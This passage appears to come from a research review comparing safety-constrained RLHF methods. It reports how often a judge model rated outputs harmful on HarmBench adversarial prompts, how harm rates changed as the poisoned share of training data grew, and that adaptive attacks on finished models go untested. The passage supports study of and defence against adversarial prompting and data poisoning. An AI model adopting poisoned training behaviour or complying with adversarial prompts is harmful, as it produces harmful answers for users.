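RAD's test used HarmBench, a fixed set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29 percent of prompts and more harmful on 25 percent, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. One of the gentler tail weightings did better, with 28 percent judged less harmful and 20 percent more harmful. These results modestly support tail margins.

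HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble those in training, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people who adapt their prompts could weaken it. Entesari and Fazlyab tested their method on hostile training data. When the harmful share of that data rose from 5 to 50 percent on the sentiment task, the share of harmful answers rose from 31 to 34 percent with their method and from 43 to 55 percent without a defence. None of these studies reports an attack on the finished model using prompts adapted to it.
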